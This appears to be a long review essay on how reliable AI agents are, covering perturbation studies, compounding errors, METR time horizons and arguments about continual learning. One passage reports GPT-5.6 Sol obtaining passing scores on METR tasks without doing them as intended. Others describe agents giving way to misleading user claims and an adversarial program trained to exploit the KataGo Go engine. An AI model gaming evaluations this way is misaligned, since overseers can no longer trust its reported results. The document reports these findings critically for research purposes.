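Rabanser and colleagues first published their study of agent reliability in February 2026, and the final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches and file handling, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers had GPT-4o reword each task in the careless style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. They reformatted data, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. They also made tools fail at random, with timeouts and error messages.

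Most models scored close to the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, but their tolerance of rewording varied much more. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost very little accuracy when the customer reworded the same request, while several models lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline's software allows only a few sensible actions, which limits the harm a misunderstanding can do. An agent searching the web can take a different route after a small misreading and get further from the answer with every step.

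They call it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle with changes in wording. The contrast is probably due partly to how mild the faults were. The software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but then retried each failed call up to three times, with successive success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of all calls left the agent with a lasting error. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tested agents on scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, found the opposite pattern, with larger losses from faults than from reworded requests. The near-perfect scores therefore show only that agents can handle occasional faults.

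The rewording test has flaws as well. One GAIA-style task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In a published rewording, the task is to find the population of Paris, which removes two steps of the reasoning. Mistakes like this make the altered task easier, so the test understates the loss in performance. Capping the score at 1 overstates the loss. If two models are perfectly robust but chance gives them ratios of 0.95 and 1.05, the cap lowers the second ratio to 1 and the average from 1 to 0.975.

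### Carrying on after a corrupted step

Lyu and colleagues tested how language models perform after something goes wrong partway through a task. They split 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into 3 to 13 steps, each of which uses results from earlier ones. A chemistry problem, for example, follows a molecule through a series of reactions, so a wrong structure at one step leads to a wrong final product. They then introduced one of 13 kinds of disturbance, such as an omitted temperature, an implausible measurement or a suggestion to use an unsuitable method. Each model worked through the clean and disturbed versions separately, three times each.

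An answer counted as correct only if the final result was right and the reasoning was valid. The table gives the losses in percentage points, grouped by the part of the work that the disturbance affected.

| Model | Understanding the problem | Evidence | Reasoning | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.3 | 15.4 | 43.3 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.1 | 21.1 | 47.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 25.5 | 51.9 | 23.1 |
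| GPT-5.5 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 49.7 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.0 | 20.8 | 50.7 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.7 | 18.7 | 50.0 | 36.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 53.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.1 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 41.6 |
| Average | 9.4 | 21.7 | 50.7 | 31.5 |

The researchers also measured progress, meaning whether the agent produced at each step what the next step needed. Bad evidence reduced accuracy by 21.7 points on average but progress by only 1.2. With faulty data or statistics, every model lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy but less than 4 points of progress. An observer who saw only that the agent was completing one step after another would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

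The damage often took time to appear. When the disturbance was a false citation, 74% of failures emerged only after at least two more steps, when the agent used the cited claim. Agents seldom recovered once an error had spread, and 82.9% of the effects that reached beyond the step where they first appeared were still there at the end. Repetition made some failures worse. One misleading suggestion about method lowered scores by 45 points on average, and three lowered them by 72.

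Some of these disturbances test whether an agent will contradict the user, rather than whether it tolerates a harmless change. One kind is a request for a definite conclusion from uncertain evidence, and an agent that complies fails. Another introduces an unsupported causal claim, which lowered the models' scores by 88 points on average. A loss that large suggests that agents nearly always accept such a claim when it comes up in their work, but it doesn't show that they can't tell correlation from causation when asked directly. The grading was also strict, because Claude Opus 5 and human assessors judged each answer without knowing which model had written it, and any disagreement between them counted against the model.

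### Twelve kinds of noise in office work

*AgentPerturb* (Xu and colleagues, October 2026) altered one of four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the description of a tool. Each alteration removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced incorrect information, which makes 12 combinations. A second language model checked that the goal was the same and that the agent could still reach the right answer. If the alteration had removed something essential, the agent could get it by asking the user, who would supply it.

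In one task, an agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for the target, and the target earns $466 million. The added value is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes of the earlier conversation, but left it in two places in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent looked in the deck only for the earnings, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the acquisition. The request mentioned the buyer's multiple, but the agent dismissed it as irrelevant.

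Ten models tried 50 tasks. Half came from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The other half came from Toolathlon, which requires agents to work across several software applications. Each task had one clean version and 12 altered ones. In the table, "index" is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, as of 29 September 2026.

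| Model | Index | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
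| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The losses in the bottom row are calculated from the average scores. Averaging the ten models' individual losses instead gives almost the same figure for APEX-Agents (21.6%) but a higher one for Toolathlon (29.9%), because the models with the lowest clean scores on Toolathlon tended to lose the most.

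Chance strongly affects individual entries. Each agent tried each clean task only once, so *C* rests on 25 attempts. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1 on the altered Toolathlon tasks. GLM-5.2's loss is 15 points larger only because it scored 16 on the clean tasks and Qwen3.8-Max scored 12, a difference of one task in 25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to choose the alterations. It lost little on APEX-Agents, but it lost a quarter of its score on Toolathlon.

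On the APEX-Agents benchmark, changes to the written procedure did the most damage, though several other combinations were nearly as bad. On the Toolathlon benchmark, removing information from the user's request stood out as the most harmful alteration. That result reflects the models' failure to ask questions or look further more than a sensitivity to wording.

Small alterations could do more harm than large ones. The success rate of Hunyuan-3-High, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, fell by about 5 percentage points when the researchers removed a tool, but by 21 points when they gave a working tool a false description. In one case, they described a file reader as able to open only certain kinds of file. Unlike a missing tool, a false description doesn't produce an obvious error. Each figure comes from about 20 cases, so the comparison is tentative.

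To see whether agents notice such problems, the researchers read the full records of 30 runs across 13 tasks. In each run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the altered version of a task after solving the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It expressed passing doubt in two, and in one it identified a problem but stopped work. It never suspected the information it had received. This agrees with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, but the sample consists entirely of failures by one model, the one with the largest loss on APEX-Agents, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents notice an altered input and recover.

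When Hunyuan-3-High recovered and completed altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average than on clean ones. The increase came from a few very long runs in which the agent kept repeating itself. The typical success used about as many tokens as on clean tasks.

### Do more capable models lose less?

The ten models of Xu and colleagues give a weak yes. The three with the highest index scores lost 8% on average on APEX-Agents and 17% on Toolathlon, against 27% and 35% for the other seven. The paper draws a straight line through the ten models for each benchmark without printing the slopes, but its tables contain the numbers needed to calculate them:

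| Benchmark | Change in relative loss per index point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | −0.59 percentage points | −2.2 to 1.1 |
| Toolathlon | −0.69 percentage points | −2.1 to 0.7 |

Ten more index points, the distance from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to Claude Opus 5, would therefore be associated with a loss about 6 or 7 points smaller. But both intervals include zero, ranging from a loss 20 points smaller to one 7 or 11 points larger. The researchers also found no reliable association in their own significance tests. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals show, because several of the models share a developer and the index score isn't always for the exact configuration the researchers tested.

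The exceptions are large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but Pro lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and Flash lost 46.6%. Clean scores on the same tasks predict losses no better than the index does. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents and the largest loss, while Kimi-K3 had the lowest clean score and the smallest loss. The ranking on one benchmark also barely predicts the ranking on the other.

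Results from other studies are also mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness generally improved with model size and that the newest models tolerated rewording modestly better. In the August test of four older models, o4-mini had the highest score without perturbations and lost the smallest share of it with them. But phi4-mini, the weakest model, lost a smaller share than the two in between.

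In the science problems of Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's score fell less than that of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in all four parts of the work, but GPT-5.6's fell more than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in three of the four. When the researchers inserted a false premise, GPT-5.6 dropped 31 points from a clean score of 96%, GPT-5.5 dropped 21 from 95%, and Claude Opus 5 dropped 17 from 89%. The relative losses, 32%, 22% and 19%, follow the same order. Yet in *AgentPerturb*, GPT-5.6 Sol lost much less than Claude Opus 5 on APEX-Agents and about the same on Toolathlon. Robustness seems to consist of separate behaviors, such as checking a source or asking for a missing figure, and a model can show some of them without the others.

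More capable models can do better on altered tasks even if their relative loss never shrinks. If a model loses 25% of its score when tasks are altered, improving from 64 to 80 on clean tasks also takes it from 48 to 60 on altered ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.6 on the altered APEX-Agents tasks, which is higher than six of the other nine models scored on the clean ones. The score on altered tasks matters more for general AI than the relative loss, because an employer cares whether the work gets done under ordinary conditions. That score has risen with capability, but the evidence doesn't support expecting the gap between clean and ordinary conditions to close by itself as models improve.

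### Opponents who search for weaknesses

The alterations in these studies were not designed to defeat a particular model. An opponent who looks for a model's weak points can find much worse failures. The best-known example involves KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and rewarded the attacker for winning repeated games against it. The attacker came to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs can beat the attacker.

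The attacker's most effective strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save its stones. A human player would easily see the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without help from a computer during play.

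KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. The second defence trained attacker and defender against each other over many rounds, and the third replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring. Go should favour defenders, since the rules never change and the programs are very strong in ordinary play.

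The attack also shows how limits in robustness and in-context learning can combine. The attacker could practise against an opponent that never learned from its defeats, whereas a professional who lost to the ring once would watch for it in the next game. Scale alone has not made language models reliably resistant to inputs chosen to make them fail, either.

### How people compare

A system only needs to be about as robust as good professionals to meet the occupational definition of general AI. Lyu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Rabanser and colleagues did not give their altered tasks to people, so we don't know, for example, how many bankers would have missed the deleted 17.1. Rabanser and colleagues note only that people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly in the original wording.

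Psychologists have run similar tests on people for decades. In a well-known puzzle by Peter Wason, participants see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Griggs and Cox reported in 1982 that none of their participants solved an abstract version, while about three quarters solved one with the same logical structure about the legal drinking age. By the standard of *GSM-Symbolic*, which changes only the surface of a problem, this is a huge drop in performance.

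People also give way to social pressure, as models did when a user claimed that an authority favoured another conclusion. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On their own, they were right more than 99% of the time. When everyone else confidently gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it in about 37% of cases, a relative loss in accuracy of more than a third. The comparison with language models is loose, because Asch's participants faced a room full of people, and most participants knew that the others were wrong.

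## Long tasks and accumulating errors

A month of office work takes thousands of small steps, so a system that rarely gets any one of them wrong can still fail at the whole job. Yann LeCun, who made the architectural argument with Dupoux and colleagues, thinks this will keep language models from becoming general AI. Researchers have since measured how well models do on long tasks, and their results can be compared with his reasoning.

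### LeCun's argument

LeCun starts from the fact that a language model writes one token at a time. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The same formula can describe an agent's actions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a thread in which LeCun acknowledges that training can make *e* smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. PPC Land reports that he called models that write token by token "doomed" in his slides for a New York University seminar, where he presented an alternative design.

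With an error rate of *e* per token, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/*e* tokens. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) puts this at about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the feasible length ten times greater. The formula implies only that a model, like a person, can't work forever without a mistake, and it sets no maximum length.

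LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose an agent misunderstands 5 tasks in 100 and gets a fifth of the steps wrong in those, but makes no mistakes in the other 95. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes 95% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

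The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. If the agent with a 1% error rate tests its work and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. How often real agents repair their mistakes depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues found that agents rarely recovered once a planted error had spread through a science problem. In programming, an agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong.

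### Whether mistakes breed mistakes

Errors could also make further errors more likely, which would be worse than independent errors for an agent that relies on repairing its mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this effect in an experiment that separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, they named the words to look up, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, looking up "apple" and then "river" takes the total from 0 to 12 to 7. The model already has the plan and all the facts it needs, so it can fail only by looking up a number wrongly, adding wrongly or losing track of the total.

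Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply one early mistake carried forward.

The decline might have come from the long context or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the same length with different shares of wrong answers. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers. In-context learning is a plausible explanation, since wrong sums in the history also serve as examples of how to add.

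Larger models still showed this effect, but it largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. The experiment therefore supports LeCun's worry about models that answer immediately, but weakens it for the reasoning models that developers now sell. However, looking up numbers is much simpler than professional work, and a model that can ignore an earlier error in a sum may still rely on a wrong assumption in its own report.

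Sinha and colleagues also use the compounding formula to argue for further scaling. Progress can be slow on short tests but fast on long ones. For example, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes tasks ten times longer feasible.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measurements of long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which took from one second to 16 hours. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

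METR fits a curve to each model's results, with the human time *t* on a logarithmic scale:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Task length is the time a human needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

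### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a simpler curve fits the same results about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives an agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

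probability of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens, and it would make sense if long tasks were chains of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% one. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. The table compares this prediction with estimates from METR's original tasks. Ord supplies the first pair of horizons, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the second from METR's report on GPT-5. METR estimated the third pair in late 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds that pair's 50% horizon to 4 hours 50 minutes.

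| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Constant hazard rate | | | 0.32 |

If its hazard rate had been constant, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was shorter, so the model was less reliable on fairly short tasks than its 50% horizon would imply or, equivalently, better at long tasks than its 80% horizon would imply. A lower ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

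METR's curve may exaggerate the contrast. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon comes from the same two parameters that describe the whole curve, so it is not a separate measurement. If a model improves on the hardest tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the estimated 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on any task.

### Why the curve is flat

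A declining hazard rate would explain a low ratio. An agent that survives the first part of a task, perhaps because it has understood the problem, would then be less likely to fail later. Ord adopted this view in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he abandons the constant rate after seeing a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

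probability of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant if *k* = 1 and declines if *k* is smaller. The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and came to 0.37 for people. People would therefore do better than AI agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a *k* closer to the human value because its 80% horizon was so short, and he was puzzled that it didn't.

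But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same flat curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%, and its hazard rate never changes within a task. Its success rate over the whole set is

0.6 × 0.5^(*t*/20 hours) + 0.4 × 0.5^(*t*/30 minutes)

This corresponds to a success rate of 80% on tasks of about 28 minutes and 50% on tasks of about 5 hours 17 minutes. The ratio of the two lengths is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. The long tasks that the agent completes are mostly of the easy kind, so its hazard rate appears to decline. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

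Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version of this result. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible both with constant hazard rates that differ between tasks and with rates that rise during each task. No amount of data of this kind can distinguish between the two, because each task has only one length.

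Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two successes in a row on 30-minute tasks should be as likely as one success on an hour-long task. If it rises, the two short successes should be more likely, because a model that reaches the second half hour of a long task is more likely to fail there than in the first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model whose results clearly showed a declining hazard rate. The results for the five leading models in the older set pointed towards a rising rate.

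That finding depends on several assumptions, including that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In the newer results, the evidence for it in the leading models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or just that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for a model. Testing the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums, could distinguish these explanations.

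METR's runs, however, are evidence against independent errors. Zhao cites a finding that a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the failure therefore comes from tasks a model can't do, and less from random errors at individual steps.

### The trend and the limits of the test

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the gains mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In Ord's first model, a doubled horizon means failures per human minute have halved. *e* has fallen quickly without the change of design LeCun calls for, though he may be right that it never reaches zero.

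Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update to the tasks and software, METR (2026) put the doubling time since then at 89 days, down from its previous estimate of 109. Estimates for individual models changed more, with GPT-5's rising from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new ones. In March 2026, METR cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20% to fix a problem in the analysis.

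*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time of models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would multiply or divide a model's horizon by 2.3. The growth rate is therefore better established than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which might distort the growth rate.

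Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

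By spring 2026, the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A horizon of several days is therefore extrapolated from a model's success rate on shorter tasks.

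Such extrapolation magnifies small differences in success rate. If β is 0.6, roughly the value implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons, a model that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 81 hours, while one that completes 90% of them has a 50% horizon of 312 hours. A handful of runs can move the measured success rate from 80% to 90%.

Cheating had become a serious problem for METR's estimates by June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained a passing score without doing the task as intended. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours under a strict treatment of those runs and more than 270 hours, almost seven working weeks, under a lenient one. METR did not consider either figure robust. Cheating is also a reliability problem, because an employer would not want a worker who passes inspection by deception.

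*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November 2026, evaluates publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. Its full title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

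### Tasks inside AI companies

Nearly all of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning is most effective on this kind of work. Horizons on real research tasks are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) infers from two AI companies' data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

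Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, whereas the companies' researchers know their own code. Naam mentions estimates that someone with that knowledge may work up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. He also inferred the longer horizons in his comparison from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, rather than measuring them directly.

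Naam also claims that the real horizon is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend. He read OpenAI's first figures, for January to July 2026, as flat. The newer figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are harder to read that way. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

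Drawing METR's type of curve through these two groups, treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives rough horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes | 0.25 |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.12 |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with about three months in METR's trend since 2024, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam is therefore right that the horizon on real tasks grew more slowly, but the size of the difference depends heavily on his choice of 80%. The 80% figures are also the least certain, because they are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell much as it did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. In both cases, models became able to do many more long tasks, but their reliability on short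 tasks did not improve to a comparable degree.

OpenAI's data can't show how much of this is due to the models. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If they began delegating harder work, the figures understate the progress.

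### Reliability beyond the 80% horizon

A success rate of 80% is too low for many jobs, and the data provide little information about higher rates. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies 15 seconds. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", because curves that fit the data about equally well differ so much at the extremes. Running the same tasks more times wouldn't be enough to settle this, because measuring a 99% horizon also requires that almost none of the tasks be broken. If one task in a hundred were broken, it would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

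A horizon also doesn't distinguish an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks from one that completes each task half the time. The first is more useful, because users can learn which tasks to give it. Zhao reports results from Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which four runs of the same task all succeed half the time. It was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. Current agents are therefore more consistent than Ord's first model implies, at least on unaltered tasks.

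METR's original tasks also covered only software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared other kinds of work and found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer through its screen.

Finally, each task in these tests is self-contained, so the tests don't measure learning from one task to the next. A model could have a 50% horizon of a month on tasks that experts can specify in advance and still be unable to learn a job over a month. Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can do that kind of learning.

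## Evidence from use

A language model's results in real work have more possible explanations than its test scores do. A company may get little from a model because the model can't learn or makes too many mistakes. But the company may also be slow to change, its staff may be unable to check the output fast enough, the model may cost too much, or nobody may have given the model the information it needed.

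### Patel's argument

The best-known argument from experience is Patel's (2025) *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and he wanted them to work. He had models tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10.

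Although Patel accepts that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, he complains that it doesn't improve from there. He can adjust the instructions, but he can't give it the kind of general feedback that makes an employee better over six months. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

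Patel compares working with language models to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Reinforcement learning could improve a model at a particular task, but someone would have to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, whereas Patel's human editors became very good without one.

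Models do learn within a session. When Patel writes an essay with a model, the first few paragraphs it suggests are bad, but after he rewrites one and shows it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph can be good. The model loses this grasp of his style when the session ends. Summaries of earlier work help only partly. He reports that Claude Code would often undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

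Patel therefore rejects a claim by Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who told him that even if AI progress stalled, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task. He thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped. Models would do many subtasks fairly well, but firms couldn't use them as employees. He would bet at even odds that an AI will be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

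In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, which researchers were still improving years after GPT-3. He predicted that in 2026 AI companies would release something they called continual learning. He thought this would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

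In the December essay, Patel also draws an inference from the companies' spending on training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general AI isn't close if they won't. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that expected models to learn on the job in three years would still want to sell one that can use Excel now. Patel considers a related reply, that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately, and accepts it for browsers and similar tools.

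Patel doesn't accept this for skills specific to one workplace. A biologist he met has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will face another small problem like this tomorrow. Hiring a person is worthwhile because nobody has to set up a training run for each of these problems.

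### Lambert, Mowshowitz and Greenblatt

In his reply, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert objects to using people as the standard for AI. Engineers who wanted to fly stopped imitating birds and built aircraft, and he expects AI to develop similarly. He writes that language model systems will learn continually, but not as humans do, and that they already pick up subtle context quickly. He has found that ChatGPT's memory feature works much better than it used to. He also thinks AI should add to human labour and needn't replace it person for person.

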